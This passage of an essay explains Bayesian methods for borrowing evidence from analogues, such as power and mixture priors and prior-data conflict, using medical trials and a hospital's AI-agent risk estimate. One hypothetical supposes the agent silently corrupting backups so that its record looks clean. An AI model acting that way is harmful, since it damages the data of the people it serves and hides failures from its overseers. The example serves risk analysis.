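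Efron describes doctors who had scored the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers and wanted to predict the score of a possible donor aged 55. The only 55-year-old volunteer had scored −0.01. A straight line fitted to all the volunteers' ages and scores gave −1.46 at that age, and Efron expects most statisticians to prefer this figure because it also draws on the other 156 people.

However, adding covariates requires more cases. In the James–Stein formula, the amount of shrinkage is proportional to *k* − *r* − 2, where *r* is the number of coefficients to estimate, including β₀. With five analogues and one covariate, this factor is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. A second covariate makes it zero, so the formula does no shrinking. Also, if every analogue needed approval before deleting data and the new agent doesn't, then *x* is 0 for all of the analogues and their records contain no information about β₁.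 More cases of the same kind wouldn't help. New technologies often differ from all their predecessors in this way, and the analyst then has to supply β₁ by judgement.

### A target with no data

Suppose the safety officer finds five analogues that seem exchangeable with the new agent and with each other. Their annual rates of severe failure, treated here as known exactly, are 10⁻², 10⁻²·⁵, 10⁻³, 10⁻³·⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −2, −2.5, −3, −3.5 and −4, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.79.

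The group mean is uncertain because it is estimated from only five cases. Its standard error is 0.79/√5 = 0.35, and the 95% interval is −3 ± 2.78 × 0.35. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five cases give only a rough estimate of the spread. In ordinary units, the interval runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

The range for the hospital's agent is wider than that interval, because the agent is a sixth case and will differ from the group mean as the other five do. Its variance is τ² + τ²/5, where the first term accounts for the agent's own distance from the mean and the second for uncertainty about the mean. The square root is 0.87, so the prediction interval is −3 ± 2.78 × 0.87, or −5.4 to −0.6. In ordinary units, that is about 4 in a million to 25% a year. On the log scale, it is almost two and a half times as wide as the interval for the mean.

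Even this range may be too narrow. Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval for meta-analysis with a larger multiplier, 3.18 for five cases, which would give a range here of about 2 in a million to 57%. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this adjustment ad hoc. The multiplier 2.78 is correct when the rates are known exactly and their distribution is a true bell curve, but real analogues meet neither condition.

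Higgins and colleagues compare two collections of studies to show how misleading a group mean can be. One consists of eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein given to critically ill patients, whose results differ only by chance. The other consists of 80 invented studies whose results conflict, built so that the collection's mean and standard error exactly match those of the first. A reader who saw only those two numbers could not tell a consistent effect from one that helps in some places and harms in others.

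More data on each analogue would not help the hospital, because the example already assumes that the five rates are known perfectly. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between cases. More analogues would help somewhat, by estimating the mean and the spread more precisely, but they could not reduce the uncertainty below τ. Even with thousands of analogues, if the spread stayed the same, the 95% range for the agent would still run from about 3 in 100,000 to 3.5%. To narrow that range, the hospital needs a covariate that explains some of the spread, or direct evidence.

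Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, express this floor as a number of patients. If σ₁ is the standard deviation that a single patient's result contributes, then past studies, however many and however large, are worth at most (σ₁/τ)² patients in a new study. When τ is a quarter of σ₁, that is 16 patients. In one of their examples, four earlier trials with 363 patients are used to predict what share of patients on placebo will recover from ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in the next trial. The prediction is 11%, with an interval from 3% to 34%, and is worth about 21 patients.

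For the agent, even an unlimited number of cases like the five analogues would be less informative than a record containing one severe failure. An estimate of the logarithm of the rate from such a record has a standard error of roughly 0.43, while the spread among the analogues is 0.79.

The central value of the range, 10⁻³, is a median, so the agent's rate is as likely to be above it as below. The probability of a severe failure next year is the average over all the possible rates, which is higher than the median because the high rates contribute most to it. For a bell curve on the log scale with a mean of −3 and a spread of 0.79, the average is about 0.5%, or five times the median.

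Now suppose testers produce a direct estimate of 10⁻¹, or one severe failure every ten years. Their simulated network is crude, and they think their figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so *s* = 1 on the log scale. The weight on the direct estimate is 0.79²/(0.79² + 1²), or about 0.38. The pooled estimate is −3 + 0.38 × 2, which is about −2.2, or 0.6% a year. This is about a seventeenth of the testers' figure and six times the group's median. Its 95% range is from about 1 in 2,800 to nearly 10%. The calculation treats the group mean as known, and allowing for uncertainty in that mean raises the weight on the direct estimate to 0.43 and the pooled estimate to 0.7%.

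Because of the Clemente problem, this shrinkage may or may not improve the hospital's estimate. If the agent is an ordinary member of the group, the testers probably got a high figure partly by chance, and 0.6% is the better estimate. If the agent is unusually dangerous, shrinking the estimate toward the analogues discounts the best evidence of that danger.

### Estimating the spread from a handful of cases

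The value of τ used so far, 0.79, is itself an estimate from five numbers. The usual 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five cases runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, or from 0.47 to 2.27 here. With three analogues and the same observed spread, it would run from 0.41 to about 5. The table below shows how the results change across the five-case interval, with the group mean held at 10⁻³.

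| τ | Weight on the direct estimate | Pooled estimate | 95% range with no direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 18% | 0.23% | 0.012% to 0.8% |
| 0.79 | 38% | 0.6% | 0.003% to 3.5% |
| 2.27 | 84% | 4.7% | 0.000004% to over 100% |

The five analogues are compatible with every row, even though the pooled estimate in the last row is 20 times the estimate in the first. The upper limit of more than 100% is impossible. It is a sign that the model doesn't suit probabilities when the spread is this large, and that the analogues no longer constrain the estimate.

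In real cases, the rates are uncertain too, and estimates can differ by chance even when the true rates are identical. The analyst therefore has to separate τ, the spread of the true rates, from sampling error. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) points out that common estimates of τ are often exactly zero when there are few studies. An analyst who accepts that zero unintentionally treats every case as having the same true rate. Simulations in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) showed that intervals which treat the estimated τ as the true value typically contain the new case less often than they should. Intervals that allowed for the uncertainty in τ usually reached their intended 95% coverage, provided there were more than three studies.

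A Bayesian analysis allows for uncertainty about τ by giving it a prior and averaging over its possible values. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, tested several priors on a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, in eight schools. A uniform prior, which treats every value of τ as equally plausible, worked well with all eight schools. The results mostly supported values of τ below 20 points on a test scored from 200 to 800. When Gelman kept only the first three schools, the same prior allowed unreasonably large values of τ and so gave too little shrinkage. With only one or two groups, it leads to an infinite τ, and therefore no pooling, regardless of the data.

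Another popular prior, the inverse-gamma, had the opposite fault. Though meant to be uninformative, it concentrated probability on spreads near zero and pulled the schools' estimates too close together. For fewer than about five groups, Gelman suggests a prior that makes very large spreads unlikely without ruling them out. For the three schools, he used a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and falls slowly, with a scale of 25 points.

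Medical statisticians often meet this problem, because many reviews find only two or three trials. *Methods for information-sharing in network meta-analysis*, by Nikolaidis, Woods and colleagues (2025), pools trials in adults with trials in children, so it has only two groups from which to estimate how much groups differ. Its model must also assume that the spread is the same for every pair of treatments. Röver and colleagues give an example with two small trials of a drug to prevent rejection after liver transplants in children. The trials alone were compatible with any spread between trials (τ) from zero to 10 or 20 on the natural-log scale, where a τ of 1 means that two typical trials differ by a factor of 2.6. So the distribution for τ after the analysis looked almost the same as the prior.

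The prior in that example was a half-normal distribution (the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero) with a scale of 0.5. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) also recommends this prior for many applications, and a scale of 1 where very large differences are possible. Röver and colleagues argue that overestimating τ is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ widens the intervals and pulls each estimate less towards the group. For the hospital's agent, too small a τ would be more dangerous, because it would shrink an alarming test result almost to the level of the analogues.

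The prior for τ can also come from data. Researchers have collected the spreads found in thousands of past meta-analyses, and Röver and colleagues cite one such collection for odds ratios, which measure how much a treatment changes the odds of an event. Based on that collection, the predicted τ for a new meta-analysis has a median of 0.28 and a 5% chance of exceeding 1.16. *The Quantification of Replicability* applies the idea to genetics, where there may be few studies of a particular gene variant paired with a particular regulatory protein, but there are many similar pairs to learn from.

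Applying the medical figures to AI would be a mistake. The five analogues' spread of 0.79 on the base-10 scale is 1.8 on the natural-log scale, well above what one would expect from the medical collection. That collection describes how much a treatment's effect varies between trials designed to be comparable. Röver and colleagues note that raw event rates vary more, so they doubled the scale of their prior for the colitis example. An analyst who wants an empirical prior for the spread among AI analogues would have to find other groups of technologies with known failure rates and argue that those groups were as mixed as the AI analogues.

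## Discounting borrowed evidence

Partial pooling requires an estimate of how much the risk varies between cases. One or two analogues are too few to provide that estimate, so the analyst has to set the discount some other way. Medical statisticians have developed many methods for doing so, and they can lead to opposite decisions on the same data.

### Four families of methods

In their 2021 review of 89 papers, Nikolaidis and colleagues sorted the methods into four families by the relationship each assumes between direct and indirect evidence.

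Functional methods connect the target and the analogue by a fixed rule. The simplest rule, used in lumping, is that both have the same true value. A weaker rule might be only that a higher dose of a drug works at least as well as a lower one. An analyst could similarly assume that the hospital's agent fails at least as often with permission to delete data as without it.

Partial pooling is one of the methods based on exchangeability. One variant, the random walk, ties the estimate for each dose or follow-up time to the estimate for its neighbour instead of to a group mean. It might suit successive versions of an AI model, if each version mostly resembles the one before.

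Prior-based methods analyse the indirect evidence first, then use the result as the prior when analysing the direct evidence. Without a discount, this is mathematically the same as lumping, so these methods differ mainly in how they weaken the prior.

Multivariate methods use correlations between quantities. For example, if cancer drugs that delay tumour growth also tend to prolong life, a trial that measured only tumour growth still gives some information about survival. Small oversteps by AI agents could help estimate the risk of severe failures in the same way, but only if somebody had records of both for many systems.

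Nikolaidis and colleagues found that researchers often use one family of methods for a given kind of problem without explaining why. For example, none of the papers they reviewed used priors to share information between different treatments. Few of the papers measured how strongly their chosen method borrowed.

### A power prior for the agent

The power prior is the easiest discount to calculate. It raises the likelihood of the analogue's data to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with a starting prior, π₀:

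π(*p*) ∝ *L*(*p* | analogue data)^α × π₀(*p*)

The analogue's data count in full at α = 1, which is lumping, and are ignored at α = 0, which is splitting. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that if the starting prior for a failure rate is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the analogue had *r* failures in *n* trials, the discounted prior is Beta(*a* + α*r*, *b* + α(*n* − *r*)). Each of the analogue's trials, whether a failure or a success, therefore counts as α of a trial.

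Suppose the hospital group finds that comparable agents had 4 severe failures in 400 system-years (a system-year is one system running for one year). Its own agent has run for 10 system-years without a severe failure. The starting prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), and each system-year counts as one trial. At one-tenth weight, the analogues contribute 0.4 failures and 39.6 successes, which updates the prior to Beta(0.9, 40.1). Adding the agent's 10 failure-free years gives Beta(0.9, 50.1), with a mean of 0.9/51, or 1.8%.

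| Weight on the analogues (α) | System-years borrowed | Estimated annual risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5% | 17% |

Discounting the analogues raises the estimate here, even though nobody has learned anything bad about the agent. The discount moves the estimate towards the starting prior, whose mean is 50%, and ten clean years are too few to pull it far down. With a different starting prior, the same discount would lower the estimate. For example, Beta(0.01, 9.99) has a mean of 0.1% and counts as 10 imaginary system-years. With that prior, the estimate is 0.95% if the analogues get full weight, 0.68% if they get one-tenth weight and 0.05% if they get none. Dismissing the analogues as irrelevant may feel cautious in both cases, but in the second it cuts the estimated risk by a factor of almost 20.

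### Counting what was borrowed

The effective sample size is the number of direct observations that borrowed evidence is worth after discounting. For a power prior, it is α times the size of the analogue's record, as *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains, so a weight of one-tenth on 400 system-years borrows 40. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), suggests comparing this number with the amount of direct evidence. The agent has 10 system-years of its own, so even after a 90% discount the analogues supply 80% of the combined 50 system-years.

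Other methods have no such simple formula, and different definitions of effective sample size can give different answers. The FDA therefore asks drug companies to report the effective sample size across the whole plausible range of results. It can exceed the number of patients in the source study if patients in the target population vary more, because 100 precise measurements may carry as much information as 150 noisy ones.

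A fixed power doesn't limit how much the borrowed evidence can count as the analogues' record grows, a flaw that is easy to miss when the record is small. *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* notes that raising a bell-curve likelihood to the power α is the same as dividing its variance by α. As the record grows, the variance shrinks towards zero, even after it is divided by 0.1. With 400 failures in 40,000 system-years, a power of 0.1 would borrow 4,000 system-years and outweigh anything the hospital could observe. In a hierarchical model, the spread between cases sets a floor on the variance.

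### Discounts that respond to the data

The FDA calls the power prior a static method because the analyst fixes the amount of borrowing before seeing the target's data. Dynamic methods borrow more when the target's data resemble the analogue's more closely.

The robust mixture prior does this by combining two priors. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) gives it as

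π(θ) = *w f*₁(θ) + (1 − *w*) *f*₂(θ),

where *f*₁ is the posterior from the analogue's data and *f*₂ is a vague prior that ignores them. The weight *w* is the analyst's probability that the analogue's record applies to the target. Bayes' rule then updates it to

*w*′ = *w m*₁ / (*w m*₁ + (1 − *w*) *m*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the probabilities that the two priors gave to the data that in fact arrived. If the target's record contradicts the analogue's, *m*₁ is small and the weight falls.

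Suppose the hospital starts with *w* = 0.5, using the undiscounted record of the 400 system-years for *f*₁ and Beta(0.5, 0.5) for *f*₂. Ten clean years had a probability of 89% under the first prior and 18% under the second. The weight on the analogues therefore rises from 50% to 84%, and the estimated risk is 1.7% a year. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) warns that the initial weight does not cap the final one.

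The rise is also weaker evidence for the analogues than it seems. It happened mainly because the vague prior had put half its probability on rates above 50%, so almost any sensible alternative would have fit the data better. A mixture prior compares the analogues with whatever second component the analyst chose, and a poor choice inflates the analogues' weight.

No dynamic method can adjust *w* before the target has a record, so *w* stays at the value the analyst chose. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026), which borrows between types of cancer when choosing drug doses, describes this as a limitation of every Bayesian borrowing design. It still favors mixtures over a full hierarchical model when there are only a few groups, because a mixture doesn't require an estimate of the spread between groups.

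The commensurate prior puts the discount on the difference between the two true values:

θ_target ~ N(θ_analogue, 1/κ)

The precision κ controls the borrowing, with higher values holding the target closer to the analogue. Analysts often give κ a two-part "spike-and-slab" prior. Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) centred the spike on a precision of 20, at which the two effects typically differ by a factor of about 1.25 if they are measured on the log-odds scale. The slab covers very low precisions, at which the analogue has little influence. The data help determine how much weight each part gets.

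All these methods keep the borrowed evidence centred on the analogue's own result. A commensurate prior, for instance, allows the agent to be more or less dangerous than its analogues but treats both as equally likely. If the engineer expects the new agent to fail more often because it takes more actions per day, none of these discounts can account for that.

### Adjusting for a known bias

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, estimate how wrong each past study is likely to be, and in which direction. They first write down the exact target question. For each study, they then imagine an ideal version, with the same patients, treatment and outcome but no flaws in its conduct. Differences between the real study and the ideal version are internal biases, such as a failure to randomize. Differences between the ideal version and the target question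 are external biases, such as a different dose.

Assessors estimate each bias separately. For an internal bias, they ask what apparent effect it would produce if the treatment did nothing, and mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. This is a 67% range. Turner and colleagues chose it over the usual 95% because people judge moderate probabilities better than extreme ones. Adding up the biases gives study *i* an expected total bias μᵢ with variance σᵢ², and its result *yᵢ* then has

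mean θ + μᵢ and variance *sᵢ*² + σᵢ² + τ²,

where θ is the true effect in the target setting, *sᵢ* is the study's standard error and τ is any spread that the biases don't explain. The analyst subtracts μᵢ from the result and uses the larger variance. Biases that scale with the size of the effect, as a wrong dose would, need a slightly different formula.

Their example is anti-D immunoglobulin, which is injected into pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to stop them from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. NICE had based its guidance mainly on the two studies closest to British practice. Turner and colleagues used eight studies, only one of which was a randomized trial. In a Swedish study, the women received a single dose of 1,250 units instead of two doses of 500, and many of the untreated women had given birth years earlier. The paper's own authors served as the four assessors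 and marked a range for each bias in each study.

Before adjustment, the combined odds ratio was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46, where anything below 1 favours the injection. After adjustment, it was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The result still favoured the injection, but its variance had almost tripled, as if the studies had recorded about 35 cases of antibody formation instead of 90. Adjusting for additive biases alone cut the effective number of cases in the largest study, one of the two NICE had relied on, by about three quarters. Selecting the most relevant studies and taking them at face value had made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

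The four assessors' separate answers ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31, but the assessors were co-authors, so their agreement is modest reassurance. They also acknowledge that their method probably discounts too little, because it treats the biases in different studies as independent, when studies of the same kind tend to share the same flaws.

Suppose the engineer thinks the agent's failure rate is probably between one and nine times that of the analogues, again as a 67% range. The middle of that range on a log scale is a factor of three, so the analogues' 1% becomes 3% a year. The four failures gave the logarithm of the rate a variance of about 1/4. The engineer's uncertainty adds (ln 3)², or 1.21, for a total of 1.46, the same variance as a record with about 0.7 failures. The adjusted analogues are therefore equivalent to about 23 system-years at a rate of 3%. Unlike the rise from 1.1% to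 1.8% under the power prior, this increase comes from the engineer's judgment about the agent, which the safety officer can dispute.

### Immunoglobulin for sepsis

In 2025, Nikolaidis and colleagues applied the main methods to a real decision to see how much the choice of method matters. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and some doctors add immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood) to standard care. The decision was whether to do this for adults, who had been studied in 17 randomized trials with 2,300 patients. The borrowed evidence came from 11 trials with 4,071 children, nearly 3,500 of them in a single trial.

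The adult trials had inconsistent results. In an earlier assessment that used them alone, different statistical models predicted odds ratios for death from 0.68, a clear benefit, to 1.27, a harm. The children's trials had more consistent results and suggested a smaller benefit, which was not statistically significant. Borrowing from them therefore moved the adult estimate towards no effect.

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran each method on two base models. The fixed-effect model adjusts for treatment duration, then assumes that the trials in each population share one true effect. The random-effects model lets the true effects differ between trials and adjusts for trial quality.

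| Method | Fixed-effect result | Random-effects result |
|---|---|---|
| Informative prior, no discount | Same as lumping | Much smaller shift |
| Mixture prior | Nearer to lumping | Much smaller shift |
| Multi-level model (partial pooling) | Close to splitting | Similar to the mixture prior |
| Commensurate prior | Close to splitting | Nearer to lumping |
| Power prior | Between splitting and lumping | Beyond lumping for many weights |

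The informative and mixture priors borrowed less under random effects, partly because Nikolaidis and colleagues built them from a prediction for a new trial instead of from the children's average. The prediction is wider than the average, as it was for the hospital's sixth case.

The last entry in the table is the strangest, because a discount is supposed to weaken the borrowed evidence, but here it made the evidence from children more discouraging. The cause was the one very large children's trial, which found no effect, while the small ones found a fairly strong benefit. In a random-effects analysis, a trial's weight is roughly 1/(*s*² + τ²), so the spread τ stops a large trial from dominating. A power prior replaces *s*² with *s*²/α, so τ² limits the large trial less as α falls. With invented variances of 0.005 for the large trial and 0.5 for a small one, and τ² = 0.1, the large trial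 counts about six times as much as the small one at full weight and 34 times as much at α = 0.1. In the sepsis data, the small trials had almost no influence at powers below 0.2.

Health economists judge such treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a threshold of £30,000 per QALY. Under the fixed-effect model, the cost per QALY ranged from £20,542 to £55,316 depending on the method, so a health system applying that threshold would have paid for immunoglobulin if it borrowed little evidence but not if it borrowed heavily.

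Both would also have been fairly confident. The probability that the treatment was worth its price was about 80% with little borrowing and about 10% with heavy borrowing. The calculated value of another trial was therefore low at both ends and highest in between, at a power of 0.2 to 0.3. An assessor who tried only one method could have concluded that the question was settled, without learning that another reasonable method gave the opposite answer.

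The random-effects model gave costs from £16,430 to £25,530, all below the threshold, so the results depended on how to model disagreement among the trials as well as how to borrow evidence. Another trial was worth its cost under every method.

### Why the best fit can be the wrong choice

Nikolaidis and colleagues argue against choosing how much to borrow by how well the model fits the data, though statisticians often choose between models this way. When the direct and indirect evidence conflict, a method that borrows heavily fits badly, so choosing by fit always favours the direct evidence, which may be wrong. If the adult trials were small and biased and the children's trials were sound, moving the adult estimate away from the adult data would improve it, even though the fit would be worse.

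The hospital could easily face this situation. Its direct evidence might come from a crude simulated network, and its analogues from properly investigated real incidents. If the two conflicted, the hospital would have reason to check the simulation as well as the analogues. Nikolaidis and colleagues want experts to discuss why the evidence conflicts and then decide how much to borrow. This replaces a fixed rule with the judgement of people who may prefer a particular answer.

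### Who sets the weight

The Tigris trial, published in 2026, shows how much can depend on the weight given to borrowed evidence. It tested a cartridge that filters bacterial toxin from the blood of patients with septic shock. An earlier trial of 450 patients, EUPHRATES, had found no overall benefit, but a later analysis suggested a benefit among patients with severe organ failure and an intermediate level of toxin. Tigris enrolled 157 such patients and borrowed data from 179 similar patients in EUPHRATES at a weight of 75%, so the borrowed data counted as about 134 patients.

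After 28 days, 38.7% of the treated patients and 45.1% of the others had died. The probability of benefit was 95.3%, just above the trial's threshold of 95%. NephJC's *Bayesian leash*, a critique from an online journal club for kidney specialists, points out that the probability would have been 89.9% at a weight of 50%, and that it passes 95% only at weights of 72% or more. The prior alone gave a probability of 94.2%. The company that sponsored the trial makes the test used to select patients, and its employees helped design the study.

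Tomlinson, Al-Khafaji and colleagues published the planned 75% weight in *Bayesian methods* (2023) while the trial was still enrolling patients, so NephJC goes too far in concluding that the investigators chose a weight that guaranteed success. They argued that the earlier patients met Pocock's conditions for historical controls. They also argued that the subgroup made biological sense, because the cartridge has little to remove when toxin levels are low and cannot remove enough when they are very high. They promised to report the result at every weight from 0 to 100%, which allowed critics to find the crossing point.

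A better objection is that 75% was the wrong kind of discount. It treats the earlier result as if it came from fewer patients but leaves the estimated benefit unchanged. When researchers find a promising subgroup in a trial that failed overall, the estimated benefit in that subgroup is likely to be exaggerated. Turner and colleagues' method would have required an estimate of the exaggeration and adjusted the benefit accordingly. A dynamic discount would have borrowed less than the fixed one, but it wouldn't have removed the exaggeration. For a hypothetical fall in deaths from 44% to 37%, Tomlinson and colleagues calculated a 96% probability of benefit with the fixed weight, 90% with a commensurate prior and 80% with no borrowing.

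The FDA wants subject experts to judge how relevant the old evidence is, and statisticians to turn that judgement into a prior. It asks companies to fix and justify the prior in advance, and says it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone involved knows the results of the trials to be borrowed. An AI agent's developer usually knows most about how a new model differs from the last one, but also gains most from a low risk estimate. The hospital could have the developer describe the differences and people with no stake in the sale turn that description into a prior.

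Experts should estimate how far apart the two failure rates could be, and the weight should be calculated from their answer. This is easier than choosing a weight directly, because hardly anyone has an intuition about the right power for a likelihood, and the sepsis example shows that a smaller power doesn't always mean less borrowing. If the safety officer says, again with 67% confidence, that the agent's rate is within a factor of three of the analogues' rate in either direction, the total variance is 1.46, as in the engineer's case, compared with 0.25 for the record alone. The matching weight is 0.25/1.46, or about 0.17, and the estimated risk is 1.5% a year. If the record were a hundred times longer, the same judgement about similarity would imply a weight of only about 0.002.

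The engineer and the safety officer may not need to agree on a precise weight. If the hospital will accept any estimated risk below 2% a year, the power prior in the example gives an acceptable estimate at every weight above 0.07. They then only have to decide whether 400 system-years of other agents' experience should count as at least 28 of their own.

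## Detecting analogues that do not fit

The main sign that an analogue was a bad match is prior-data conflict, a disagreement between what the analogues predict and what the direct evidence shows. The FDA's draft guidance takes its formal definition from Evans and Moshonov (2006), who say a conflict exists when the prior puts most of its probability on possibilities that make the observed data surprising.

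An analyst can work out in advance which results would be surprising. The prior based on the analogues' 4 severe failures in 400 system-years gives the agent an 89% chance of no severe failures in its first ten system-years, a 10% chance of one, and a 0.6% chance of two or more. Two failures would therefore clearly conflict with the prior, but one would not, even though one failure in ten system-years is ten times the analogues' rate.

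### How a mixture prior responds to conflict

The mixture prior makes this comparison automatically by shifting weight towards whichever component predicted the data better. The table shows the results when the hospital starts with half the weight on the analogues' prior and half on a vague Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

| Agent's record | Probability under the analogues' prior | Probability under the vague prior | Weight on the analogues | Estimated annual risk |
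|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% | 26% |
| 0 failures in 10 years | 89% | 18% | 84% | 1.7% |
| 1 failure in 10 years | 9.9% | 9.3% | 52% | 7.3% |
| 2 failures in 10 years | 0.6% | 7.4% | 8% | 21% |
| 3 failures in 10 years | 0.03% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 32% |

The weight on the analogues stays at 50% until the agent has a record, and it barely changes after one failure. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) explains that the weight does not change when both components predict the data equally well. After three failures, the analogues have almost no influence.

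The turning point is worth finding before the data arrive, as *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) does for a planned study. In its example, six abnormal findings in the new control group would slightly raise the weight on the old controls, and seven would lower it. For the agent, the turning point is between one failure and two.

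That is too late to be much protection. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% a year, ten times that of its analogues, has a 74% chance of at most one failure in ten years, and in all those cases the weight on the analogues would rise. *WOW* (2025) describes adaptive methods with other ways to detect a conflict. In one, the analyst specifies the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Another uses a threshold for how improbable the data may be under the prior. The paper warns that adaptive methods can still borrow too heavily when there is a conflict.

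The choice of vague prior still affects how strongly a clean record supports the analogues. Ten clean years would raise the weight on the analogues to 91% if the vague prior were Beta(1, 1), but only to 62% if it were Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has a mean of 10%.

### A clean record from a dangerous system

Suppose the hospital got its ten system-years by running ten copies of the agent for a year each, and the agent slowly corrupts the backups. Nobody will notice until the hospital has to restore one, probably in the second or third year. All ten copies would have a clean first year, and the mixture prior would raise the weight on the analogues to 84%, just as it would for a safe agent.

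Adding the flaw to the model as a third possibility doesn't solve the problem, because the data cannot distinguish a safe agent from one whose failures come later. If the flaw starts with a 5% probability and the rest is divided equally between the analogues' prior and the vague prior, the ten clean years raise the flaw's probability to 9%, since a clean first year is certain if the flaw exists. They also raise the weight on the analogues to 76%. Both increases come from the vague prior, which loses weight because failures were expected under it.

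Adaptive methods therefore protect the hospital only where it has direct data that would look different if the analogue were wrong. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* has analysts first decide on other grounds whether an outside source is suitable, and apply the mixture prior only in the last of five steps. The agent could similarly ask what kinds of failure the analogues' records could not contain, then test for those. One attempt to restore a backup would reveal more about this flaw than another ten years without an incident.

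### The same mutation in three cancers

The drug vemurafenib blocks a mutated form of the protein BRAF that drives the growth of about half of melanomas. *Novel Drugs and Combination Therapies for the Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma* reports that tumours shrank substantially in 53% of 132 previously treated patients with the mutation. The same mutation, BRAF V600, occurs in some lung and colorectal cancers. Melanoma looked like a good analogue for these cancers because they shared the drug's target.

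*Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports a basket trial that gave the drug to 122 patients with different cancers that shared this type of mutation. Lung cancer responded almost as well as melanoma does, and *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a similar response rate after the trial enrolled more lung cancer patients. None of the colorectal cancer patients who took vemurafenib alone responded.

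| Cancer | Treatment | Patients | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Vemurafenib | 132 | 53% |
| Lung, first results | Vemurafenib | 19 | 42% |
| Lung, enlarged group | Vemurafenib | 62 | 37% |
| Colorectal | Vemurafenib | 10 | 0% |
| Colorectal | Vemurafenib and cetuximab | 26 | 4% |

With no responses in ten patients, the true response rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for the agent's clean runs. But response rates were also low in other studies. According to the review *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*, three drugs that block BRAF had response rates of 0% to 11% in small groups of colorectal cancer patients.

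The likely explanation involves EGFR, a cell-surface receptor that passes on growth signals. Laboratory work suggested that when a drug blocks BRAF in colorectal cancer, the cells activate EGFR, which keeps the tumour growing. Hyman and colleagues tested this by adding cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR, to their trial. Only one of 26 patients responded, though about half had some tumour shrinkage. Later, 19.5% of 220 patients responded to cetuximab combined with a different BRAF drug, encorafenib. This supports the explanation, but the rate is still well below melanoma's, so EGFR may not fully explain the difference.

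Vemurafenib is a harder case than an analogue that matched only on the surface. The mutation was causally connected to the response, as Hesse's test requires, and *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* describes consistent responses to BRAF drugs in more than 20 types of tumour. Colorectal cancer shared this cause but also had a way to bypass it. An analyst with only the melanoma and lung results would have seen two similar response rates, estimated a small spread between cancers and predicted a rate of perhaps 45% for colorectal cancer.

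A mixture prior would have revealed the mistake quickly. If the melanoma results had started with half the weight, the data from the ten colorectal patients would have cut that weight to 0.4%, while the data from the first 19 lung patients would have raised it from half to 78%. Ten colorectal patients were enough because the melanoma results implied about five responses among them and none occurred. For the hospital's agent, the analogues imply only about 0.1 failures in ten years, so a run of years without a failure cannot contradict them.

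### Why borrowing raises the false-positive rate

Regulators usually judge a trial's design by its false-positive rate, or type I error rate, and its power. The false-positive rate is the probability of declaring success if the treatment doesn't work, and power is the probability of declaring success if it does. Borrowing seems to increase power without raising the false-positive rate, at least if the method stops borrowing when the evidence conflicts.

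Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that in most standard trials, borrowing data from an earlier trial cannot increase power without also increasing the false-positive rate. In their example, 40 children take a cancer drug, and researchers want to know whether the response rate is above 20%. Without borrowing, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. A mixture prior that gives the adult data half the weight lowers the threshold to 12 children. This raises power from 42% to 56% if the drug's true response rate in children is 30%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 8.8%.

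The adult results are already known, so borrowing from them can only change how many children must respond for the trial to count as a success. A trial that ignored the adults and required at least 12 children to respond would have the same power and the same false-positive rate. To bring the false-positive rate back below 5%, the researchers have to require a posterior probability of 98% instead of 95%. This raises the required number of responders back to 13, so the adult data no longer affect whether the trial succeeds.

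The proof applies whenever a uniformly most powerful test exists, which is a test with the highest power at a given false-positive rate whatever the size of the true effect. It also extends to many two-sided comparisons if the test must be unbiased, meaning at least as likely to declare an effect when there is one as when there isn't. Basket trials are a partial exception. According to *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026), no single test is best for every combination of effects across the cancers, so borrowing can raise power for the combinations that researchers consider most plausible, but most borrowing methods were not designed to control false positives.

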